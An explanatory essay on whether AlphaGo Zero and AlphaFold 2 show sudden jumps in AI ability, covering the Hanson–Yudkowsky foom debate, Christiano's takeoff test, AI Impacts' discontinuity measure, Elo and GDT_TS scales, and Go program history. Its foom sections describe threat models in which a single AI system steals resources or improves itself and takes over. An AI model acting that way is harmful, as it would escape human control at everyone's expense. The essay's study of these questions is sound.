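# AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 as evidence for sudden jumps in AI

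## The takeoff dispute and the two systems

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 2 are AI systems from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. AlphaGo Zero plays Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had become the strongest Go program after starting from random play and learning only from games against itself, a method called self-play. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 its predictions were far more accurate than any competitor's in the field's regular blind test.

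Both results also figure in a debate over whether AI ability grows along trends that an outsider can extrapolate, or whether one project can leap far ahead of the trend and of everyone else. People who expect leaps cite the two systems as small-scale examples. Their opponents dispute how large or surprising the jumps were, or whether a board game and a scientific benchmark have much bearing on general AI.

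### Takeoff and foom

*AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this argument, defines takeoff as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) going from some threshold, often "human-level", to being capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. "Fast" and "slow", or "hard" and "soft", describe how long and how abrupt that transition is, not how soon it starts, so someone can expect AGI within a few years and still expect a slow takeoff.

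"Foom" is a narrower idea. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it unlikely, gives one of the more careful definitions in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). A small team has an AI system whose resources are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, and performance improves so much that team and system together quickly find several more, while other AI projects improve much less. The system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving itself, and in effect takes over. All of this happens within hours to months. Hanson allows for a variant in which the system crosses a natural threshold of scale instead of making a discovery. Believing in either version means believing that a single small project could outpace everyone else combined, not just that machines will become very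 smart, that they will do so soon, or that a world full of them will grow quickly.

The idea got its fullest early treatment in late 2008, when Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky based his case on the feedback that occurs when an intelligence improves the process that produced it. Natural selection produced people, and people produced science, but neither people nor science did much to redesign the process that made them. A modern physicist has the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own design would break that pattern, and Yudkowsky expected its progress to be flat below some threshold of ability and explosive above it. Hanson answered with economic history, particularly the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team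 demonstrated the computer mouse and working hypertext in 1968 and deliberately built tools for building better tools. Despite this exceptional head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced almost nobody. Hanson explained this by arguing that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky came to see this as a likely root of the disagreement, and asked "How much of the AI problem compresses to large insights", and how much is unavoidable detail.

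Hanson guessed that an economy running on machine intelligence might double in a week to a month, compared with roughly sixteen years at the time. But he rejected the claim that one project would bring about this growth alone.

### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later became the best-known gradualist, someone who expects AI ability and impact to grow without large breaks from trend, though possibly very fast. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in the debate and says Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

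The core argument of *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) has two steps. First, a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AGI before a full one. Second, a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as full AGI would. If both steps hold, the first full AGI will arrive in a world that weaker systems have already radically changed.

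Christiano made this testable by defining takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins, because any year in which output doubles also falls within a four-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, which the world economy has never achieved, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. If growth rose from 3 percent a year to 20 percent for four years, and output then doubled within a year, that would count as a slow takeoff, but going straight from 3 percent growth to a one-year doubling would not.

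In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky objected to the test on several grounds. He thought growth would most likely stay near 5 percent a year until a superintelligent system abruptly ended the world as we know it, with no period of 30 percent growth in between. He argued that regulation and institutional reluctance would keep intermediate systems from noticeably raising output. If designing a vaccine takes a day and approving it takes most of a year, an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. He also denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano's essay had anticipated this example, arguing that evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science or run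 an economy, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness all along, and things people try to improve tend to improve more steadily.

The test has a further problem, even for people who share Christiano's picture of the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. If the AI part starts small, it can grow smoothly for years and barely affect total output until shortly before it dominates. The output figures would then rise suddenly even though the technology had improved gradually.

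The test therefore concerns economic impact, so neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaFold 2 could pass or fail it. They provide evidence about ability, which is playing strength for AlphaGo Zero and predictive accuracy for AlphaFold 2. Using that evidence requires a measure of how far an advance departs from trend and some familiarity with the scales used to rate Go programs and score protein structure predictions.

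### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies historical evidence relevant to AI forecasting, defines a discontinuity in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* as an advance far above what extrapolation would have predicted. The group measures a discontinuity's size by how many years early the advance came. Ten to 100 years is moderate, and 100 years or more is large. The definition works for any technology with a record of past performance.

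AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how to measure a discontinuity in years. A researcher calculates the average yearly progress up to the last record, divides the new gain by that rate, and subtracts the years that passed since that record. Suppose the best score on some test has been rising by 5 points a year and reaches 100 in 2010, and in 2012 a new machine scores 170. The gain of 70 points equals 14 years of progress at the old rate, and only two years passed, so the discontinuity is 12 years. For an exponential trend, the researcher counts doublings instead of points. If a quantity usually doubles every three years but goes from 100 to 1,600 in two years, it has doubled four times. That equals 12 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 10 years.

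Because of the subtraction, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity when a field stands still for a century and then catches up to its old trend in a single step, however dramatic that step looked at the time.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on which past data count as the trend. Suppose the invented test score had risen slowly until 2007 and then by 10 points a year. At the recent rate, the same 70 points are seven years of progress, and the discontinuity shrinks to five years, below the group's threshold for reporting. AI Impacts leaves this choice to the researcher's judgement, with some conventions. It treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and it counts two surprising data points in a row, but not one, as a new, faster trend. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly breaks with an established trend, which excludes cases where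 the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to establish a reliable one.

The choice of metric matters at least as much. AI Impacts illustrates this with the cotton gin, which could be measured by cotton cleaned per minute in perfect conditions, by cotton cleaned per worker per day, or by the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cleaned cotton. A new gin might break the trend on one of these measures and not on another. A machine or program is therefore discontinuous only on a particular measure, relative to a particular history.

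### Elo ratings

For board games the usual measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, with 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss. If the players have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of player A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. With a 230-point lead, the exponent is −230/400, or −0.575. Ten to that power is about 0.27, and 1 divided by 1.27 is about 0.79, so the stronger player should score about 79 percent. Draws are very rare in modern Go, so this is close to the probability of winning.

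Every further 230 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 3.8. A lead of 460 points means an expected score of 93 percent, and a lead of 1,000 means 99.7 percent. Very large gaps are hard to measure directly because the stronger side wins nearly every game whether its true lead is 1,000 points or 1,200. Testers instead use opponents of intermediate strength and add up the rating gaps between them. Because the formula uses only rating differences, a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it.

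Go players have an older unit for gaps in skill, the stone, named after the extra stones a weaker player places on the board as a handicap. Christiano uses "stone" for a gap of about 230 Elo points.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. Measured against a linear trend in Elo, the list contains no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress. A four-year jump in 2008 stood out, and it had at least two causes. A strong new program, Rybka 3, took the top spot just as the Swedish testers moved some programs to a faster computer. Every Elo record reflects both a program and the hardware it ran on, so separating their effects takes extra evidence.

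### CASP and the GDT_TS scale

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a characteristic shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is cheap, but determining the shape experimentally can take months or years of laboratory work, so biologists have wanted to compute it instead.

Since 1994, researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve, or have solved but not made public, and send out only the amino acid sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures, and fully automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent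 assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, and CASP publishes everything. Because entrants cannot look up the answers, they cannot tune their methods to reproduce them. In the fourteenth round, in 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods.

The proteins differ from round to round, so the organisers grade them by difficulty. The easiest closely resemble proteins with known structures, which modellers can use as templates. Those in the hardest class, free modelling, have no detectable similarity to any known structure.

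The main score, GDT_TS ("global distance test, total score"), runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and compares the positions of one carbon atom per amino acid, the atoms that trace the protein's backbone. The score is the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom. A prediction with 50 percent of these atoms within 1 ångström, 70 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 77.5.

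AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, gives a rough guide to GDT_TS scores. Random predictions score around 20. At about 50 the gross topology is right, meaning that the chain takes roughly the correct path through space, and at about 70 the topology is accurate. Above 90, the small details are right too, including the side chains that branch off the backbone. GDT_TS does not measure side chains directly, but a model that predicts the backbone this precisely rarely gets them wrong.

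The meaning of scores near the top of the scale is less settled. Experimental structures contain errors, so even a flawless method is very unlikely to score 100. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the practical limit at about 90 and treat models above it as competitive with experiment in backbone accuracy. AlQuraishi reserves "within experimental accuracy" for scores above 95.

### The events in order

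- **October 2015:** AlphaGo, which DeepMind had trained partly on records of human games, beats the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a closed match. DeepMind announces the result in January 2016.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the most successful players of the previous decade, 4–1 in Seoul.
- **May 2017:** A newer version beats Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen.
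- **October 2017:** DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, which uses no human games.
- **December 2017:** DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which applies a more general form of the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.
- **December 2018:** CASP13 announces its results. DeepMind, entering for the first time with the original AlphaFold, ranks first on the free-modelling targets.
- **November 2020:** CASP14 announces its results. AlphaFold 2, a redesigned system, has a median GDT_TS of 92.4.

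## What fast-takeoff proponents concluded, and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky began drawing conclusions about takeoff from DeepMind's Go programs in January 2016, at first mainly about how complicated intelligence is. After AlphaGo Zero, he claimed that events had favoured him over Hanson in their old debate, and in 2021 he cited AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 in arguing against Christiano. Hanson replied in 2016 and 2017 and conceded very little.

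### AlphaGo as a warning sign

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016, and reported that the program had also won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook the same day that people sometimes asked him for signs that advanced AI might arrive soon, and that AlphaGo's win was one. He didn't count self-driving cars or the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. He counted AlphaGo because he had already told people privately that a neural network playing Go far above trend would worry him.

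Yudkowsky reasoned that Go had been hard for computers because the search techniques that work in chess work badly in Go, and strong human players rely heavily on intuition. He thought people can acquire this intuition because the human brain's way of learning generalises well to tasks it did not evolve for. AlphaGo's networks seemed to have acquired something similar. Even without looking ahead, they played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. A single DeepMind network design had also learned to play many old Atari games. Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence is probably not very complicated and that existing methods were already touching on its foundations, though he did not expect deep learning itself to lead straight to general AI.

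He also took the result as evidence that new algorithms can cause sudden jumps in competence, even when no AI is improving itself. He read DeepMind's paper as reporting a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. DeepMind wrote only that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. That describes expectations, whereas a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense depends on the record of past playing strength.

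Yudkowsky suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in programming ability, short of human level but including things that people had thought impossibly hard for AI. In 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code. Yudkowsky thought it had arrived suddenly and at a surprisingly high level. Christiano replied that such models improve smoothly as developers make them larger, and that the first version was too weak to be very useful. Yudkowsky had roughly described such an event in advance, but it did not help settle the argument because they disagreed about whether there had been a jump at all.

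In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016) connected AlphaGo more directly with foom. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first human arrival to overpopulation in five months, the time between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches. He thought the same could happen with a more general algorithm. A company would get an exciting result, put a lot of research and computing power into it, and have something far more capable a few months later. He added that the jumps get bigger as hardware improves, because each new insight can immediately run on more of it.

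Yudkowsky also argued that AlphaGo fitted his side of the 2008 debate. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and had used very few of the detailed refinements that made the best open-source programs strong. It reused Monte Carlo tree search, a widely known method that explores possible continuations of a game and spends most effort on the promising ones, but developed most of the details from scratch. Hanson had expected AI companies to trade specialised modules as the technology matured, but eight years later Yudkowsky saw no sign of this.

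Yudkowsky also claimed that AI programs pass through the human range quickly. He argued that programs are nearly always much weaker or much stronger than people, so a match DeepMind had scheduled in advance was unlikely to take place while AlphaGo was at Lee's level. Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss partly invalidated his post, and that programs might spend longer than he had thought at a stage where their play is partly superhuman but still has flaws a person can exploit. He guessed that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs". The 4–1 score also fits the simpler explanation that AlphaGo was better than Lee, but not overwhelmingly so. The Elo formula predicts about four wins in five for a player with a 230-point lead, although five games are far too few to measure the size of a lead.

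### What AlphaGo Zero added

AlphaGo first learned from human games, so it didn't show how much human knowledge a Go program needed. AlphaGo Zero passed human level after three days of training only by self-play. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) called this result evidence for his position over Hanson's.

The first concerned accumulated knowledge. Over centuries, Go players had worked out standard opening sequences and tactics and taught them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than its predecessors. In 2008 Hanson had stressed the value of such knowledge, and had explained the human advantage over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from being able to accumulate culture. Yudkowsky thought humans simply had a better brain design. He argued that if accumulated knowledge prevents an AI from quickly overtaking people, a program that does without it should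 not end up stronger. DeepMind also improved the network's design, so the comparison is not a clean test.

Yudkowsky's next reason was that one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple system. Hanson had expected that adapting AI to any particular field would take many components from many companies, which would stop any one developer from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. If nobody else could build one, Yudkowsky wrote, it was because Google had special AI chips that others couldn't get, because DeepMind was unusually good at making published ideas work, or both. The first explanation weakens his case somewhat, because a lead that depends on a rich parent company's private chips is poorer evidence that an insight alone can put a small team ahead of everyone.

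Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in matches against people. His case in 2008 had rested mostly on self-improvement, but DeepMind's researchers had achieved this by improving and simplifying the design themselves. He concluded that something resembling foom could happen without self-improvement. Computing power is a competing explanation, and he had emphasised it himself a year earlier, when he wrote that he was amazed that enough of it could make such crude training methods work.

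Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this as evidence that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he was. That inference is fair if Go tests what the two men disagreed about, because an outcome more extreme than either forecast favours whoever came closer. But such an outcome also counts against the accuracy of both. Christiano later told Yudkowsky that people who say events have proved them right must be able to say something in advance about what they expect.

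### Learning from games and learning from people

Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system. Its rules are fully known, so a program can generate as much practice as it needs. He expected Hanson to fall back on the claim that the real world is full of facts that people have gathered over centuries and that an AI could not absorb quickly. Yudkowsky argued that human survival would depend on this assumption, so people should write it down and watch for evidence against it.

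A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that most of what people know comes from other people. Someone who has never been to China can't work out facts about it from personal experience, and a general AI would likewise have to rely on human testimony, which AlphaGo Zero did not need. Large language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They depend on accumulated human knowledge, which they learn from enormous quantities of writing. But they absorb it in months of training, and Yudkowsky's main concern was whether an AI could do that quickly.

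Another commenter tried to compare AlphaGo Zero's learning with humanity's. The estimate assumed that 120 million people in history had each played two games of Go a day for 60 years, for a total of about 5 trillion games. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself, a millionth as many. But on the same assumptions, one devoted player would play about 44,000 games in a lifetime, less than a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's total. The program therefore looks far more efficient than humanity as a whole but much less efficient than a single expert. Other commenters doubted that games were the right unit, since serious players also learn a great deal by solving problems and discussing positions.

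Peter McCluskey, also commenting on Yudkowsky's post, defended Hanson's explanation of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests, and do better only on social learning. McCluskey asked why, if humans have a large advantage in general intelligence, it is so hard to see at that age. The comparison is not conclusive, because children mature much more slowly than chimpanzees. But it weakens Yudkowsky's favourite example of a better design, since the human advantage may be largely an ability to learn from others.

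### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied to AlphaGo in 2016 with an argument from the economics of innovation. A small, secretive team inside one company can sometimes improve a product greatly with a single innovation. Hanson calls such innovation "lumpy", meaning that the gain for a given effort varies widely. But big lumps are rare. Most of the value comes from many small improvements, which people find mostly through detailed practice rather than abstract theory.

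The lumps matter less for a whole country. A country combines the work of many teams, and it would seriously harm itself by refusing to share innovations with other countries. Any one innovation therefore changes its output much less than it might change a single product, and countries grow much more steadily than companies. Hanson saw the same pattern in broad software, such as an operating system with many tools. Large teams build it, and no single innovation makes much difference to how well the whole system works.

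Hanson argued that an AGI would be competent at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so its range of abilities would be closer to a country's than to a company's. A Go program has the narrow range of an ordinary software product. Even if a small team had made a big jump in Go, that would be normal for such a product and no reason to expect similar jumps in something as broad as an AGI.

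On this view, people who expect foom must believe that software leading to AGI will break the usual pattern, perhaps because it depends more on mathematics and basic theory. Small teams that share little would have to produce innovations that are much more general and much lumpier than past experience suggests. To check this, Hanson proposed collecting data on many software projects, including their scope, cost, value, team size and how much the teams shared, to see whether some class of AI programs stood out. The results would give a numerical estimate of the chance of foom. Hanson thought there was some chance of foom, but that the idea received too much attention for its importance.

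The board game Arimaa, whose inventor designed it to be hard for computers, offers a small example of the data Hanson wanted. A program beat the best human players at about the time of AlphaGo's first victories, after gaining about 400 Elo points in its last year of development. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. This fits Hanson's picture of innovation well. But the best Go programs had also improved through many small refinements, and AlphaGo overtook them while using few of these.

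In October 2017 Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's claims about AlphaGo Zero. He still accepted that the economy could grow very fast, and disputed only that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Progress in particular fields was often fast, but he thought it was slow on average across all fields, and had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might be centuries away. That estimate now looks too long, since general-purpose language models do a wide range of skilled mental work. His argument about how such systems get built doesn't depend on it.

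Hanson pointed out that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. Sorting algorithms can sort long lists far faster than any person. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, predicts better than people in many fields and is built on a simpler tool, matrix inversion. Hanson welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one needed for AGI, or anywhere near the last.

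Hanson accepted that architecture, the basic design of a system, can matter a lot for a single simple tool. But programmers solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing that complexity is usually harder than choosing the right tools. In these systems, the many details matter more than the architecture, which is what he had meant in 2008. Yudkowsky could reply that with enough good tools, a few fairly obvious combinations would do almost any job at a human level. The first team to find the last missing tool might then leap ahead of everyone. Hanson disagreed, but said neither view was easy to disprove. The best evidence would be the complexity of systems that already had broad abilities, and the human brain was arguably one.

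### How much one new tool proves

Several readers thought Hanson had gone too far in treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence for sudden jumps. One pointed out that earlier chess and Go programs had captured the structure of the game through complicated combinations of parts. AlphaGo Zero needed very little Go-specific information, and a general learning method did much of what those parts had done. Hanson had presented complexity as the main obstacle, but performance had improved even as the programs became less complex.

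Hanson replied that computer scientists had merely added one more simple tool to those they already had. He did not accept that it gave a larger advantage than earlier tools or worked on a wider range of tasks. He drew a comparison with terrorism, where a large attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, but every day without one is weak evidence that they are not. Over a long period, the two kinds of evidence may cancel out.

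A simple calculation makes the point clearer. Suppose that big general tools arrive at random, either once every ten years on average or once every five. If n of them arrive in T years, the evidence favours the faster rate over the slower one by a factor of

(0.2 / 0.1)^n × e^(−(0.2 − 0.1)T)

The result depends on how many discoveries are counted. One in ten years gives a factor of about 0.74, which slightly favours the slower rate, while three give about 2.9, which favours the faster one. One of Hanson's critics noted that similar neural networks had already succeeded at image recognition and Atari games, and regarded AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth case in a pattern. Hanson could count these as several uses of one tool, but a tool with that many uses is general, so it would be harder to maintain that AlphaGo Zero was an isolated success.

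A reader who found Hanson's model more convincing suggested they would change their mind if scientists came to agree that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex. The GPT language models are relevant to the second possibility. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had taken a standard design, used a lot of computing power and beaten many specialised programs, and then improved the results substantially just by making the model bigger. This supports Yudkowsky's view on simplicity more strongly than AlphaGo Zero does, since the GPT models could do a much wider range of tasks. It gives less support to his view that one project can outrun the rest. Kokotajlo was unsure at first how far ahead OpenAI was, and judged a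 year later that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead before others surpassed it.

Hanson's requirement that a system match the breadth of the economy is also open to question. One of his readers objected that an AI might be able to seize power without being able to manufacture anything. Hanson's own 2017 definition of foom is less strict and allows for this, since superiority at one key task, such as stealing resources, is enough to meet it. But winning at Go is not such a task, so the objection weakens Hanson's general argument more than his dismissal of AlphaGo Zero.

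### The precursor argument of 2021

By September 2021 Yudkowsky's main opponent was Christiano. Yudkowsky's argument against the claim that a slightly weaker AI would have almost as much effect runs roughly as follows:

1. A new technology affects the world in two stages. It gives a system certain abilities, and those abilities then have effects.
2. A small addition to the technology can produce a large increase in ability.
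3. A small increase in ability can carry a system past a threshold beyond which its effects are much larger.
4. Therefore a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent.

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo to support the second premise. Nearly all of AlphaGo's ingredients, down to basic operations such as multiplying matrices, existed before DeepMind started. Measured by how many ingredients were new, AlphaGo was a small step, and its precursors are easy to find. But Yudkowsky held that those precursors would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

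Yudkowsky supported the third premise with the step from AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2. The original AlphaFold was clearly a precursor, but he thought only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to begin replacing other ways of determining protein structures. A moderate improvement can matter a great deal to a biologist if it makes a prediction reliable enough to use.

Feedback can also create a threshold, and Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the previous one, the population falls to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If the figure is 1.001, the population grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expected AI systems that improve themselves to have a similar threshold, where a small difference determines whether the process dies out or runs away.

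The argument shows that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but not that large jumps are likely. Yudkowsky said he was giving counterexamples, not a forecast. Christiano had only claimed that weaker precursors would probably have large effects, and to refute that, Yudkowsky needed to show that abrupt cases are common where it matters. They also disagreed about AlphaGo itself. Christiano thought its jump amounted to a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from places where few people are investing. Companies were spending billions on software, but nobody else had a team of about 15 people, with chips from a large company, trying to build something like AlphaGo.

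AlphaFold 2 does not fully fit either Yudkowsky's or Hanson's position. Yudkowsky described it as a combination of many scattered existing ideas that only DeepMind knew how to put together, which supports his view that one laboratory can get far ahead. But in 2017 he had emphasised how simple AlphaGo Zero was, and a system that works by combining many parts is closer to what Hanson had said hard problems would require. Hanson also expected complexity to keep developers close together, because no single team could supply all the necessary parts. With AlphaFold 2, the difficulty of combining the parts may instead have helped DeepMind stay ahead.

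AlphaFold 2 is also weak evidence in Yudkowsky and Christiano's dispute over whether AI's effects on the wider world grow smoothly, because both men thought its practical effect had been small. Ten months after the CASP14 results, Yudkowsky thought that neither version of AlphaFold had changed much outside its field. He attributed this to the same regulatory obstacles he had raised against Christiano's growth test. Christiano did not know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. He would have been surprised by a result worth far more than the research had cost, but he saw no sign of one.

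### The 2025 book

The two systems play a much smaller part in Yudkowsky's later case. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, answers its title question with "Probably". Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same parts, but the human brain is three or four times larger. They conclude that gradual growth in a brain or an AI can abruptly change what it can do, and that nobody knows how close current AI systems are to such a threshold.

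AlphaGo appears only in a footnote there. The authors write that its win over Lee Sedol shocked the world, even though researchers can look back and plot steady improvement in the underlying methods. They make the same point about language models and then set it aside, because their main conclusion no longer depends on a fast takeoff. They still think one fairly likely, but argue that superintelligent AI would be just as deadly if it arrived slowly, and that the possibility of a sudden jump is mainly a reason to act soon. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide halt to the large-scale development of general AI, and suggests a possible exception for narrow systems like AlphaFold, which the authors do not consider a threat to human survival.

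## Go strength over time

Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on the size of AlphaGo's jump partly because nobody had kept as good a record of Go programs as the Swedish list for chess. Anyone who wants a trend has to piece it together from amateur ranks, exhibition matches against professionals and, from 2016, DeepMind's own Elo ratings.

Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan for strong amateurs. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, but professional grades are much closer together.

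### The record before AlphaGo

The trend Christiano relied on comes from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. For the later years she used ratings from the KGS Go Server, where programs play against people. A version of Zen, one of the two strongest commercial programs, gained nearly one dan a year there from 2009. Christiano put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 dan. Faster hardware probably accounted for around half of the long-run gain. Each doubling of computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, but fewer at higher levels.

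The evidence for the early part of the trend is much weaker. It consists of informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and by contributors to a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace also looked at the Ing challenge, a yearly contest in which the best program played young trainee professionals with a handicap. Progress averaged slightly under one stone a year but was uneven. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and another three years brought no progress.

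Early programs also had weaknesses that an opponent could learn to exploit. Nick Wedd, who compiled a list of human–computer matches on computer-go.info, gives the example of HandTalk. In 1995 it beat two trainee professionals, each about 6 dan, with a 13-stone handicap. Three years later a 5-kyu amateur who had studied its weaknesses gave the commercial version 20 stones and won. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller, a 6-dan amateur, describes giving The Many Faces of Go 29 stones in 1998 and winning by six points, a few months before the program won that year's Ing Cup.

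These games matter because the number of years of progress that AlphaGo's jump represents depends on how fast programs were improving before it. If a leading program of the late 1990s was about 6 kyu, as some of the Ing games suggest, programs then improved by about three-quarters of a stone a year until 2012. If Müller's game shows the true level, they started at about 23 kyu and improved by two stones a year. One stone a year is a reasonable middle value, but the early data don't support a precise estimate.

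Matches against professionals give a firmer starting point for 2012. The American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) reported that in March of that year Zen, running on a cluster of four PCs, beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya by 11 points with a five-stone handicap and then by 20 points with four. Wedd's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses a simple conversion to compare such games. It counts a professional 9 dan as equal to an amateur 9 dan, each professional grade as a third of a stone, and an n-stone handicap as n − ½ stones. Under this conversion, Zen's four-stone win implies a strength of at least about 5.5 dan.

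After that, progress seems to have slowed. In both 2013 and 2014, two leading programs each received four handicap stones against a 9-dan professional, and one won while the other lost. Crazy Stone, Zen's main rival, lost to a 9-dan professional with three stones in March 2015. Zen still received four stones when it beat an 8-dan professional in February 2016. Without a handicap, the German amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. So public results had barely improved in the three or four years before AlphaGo arrived.

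### DeepMind's ratings

DeepMind rated its programs by playing them against each other and against older programs, with about five seconds of thinking time per move. The ratings come from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). DeepMind names each early version after the opponent it beat. Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

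| Program | Date | Elo rating | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 version | 1,929 | 32 CPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs, many machines |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs, many machines |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs, one machine |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs, one machine |

AlphaGo Zero's rating is for a larger network that trained for 40 days, not the version that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training.

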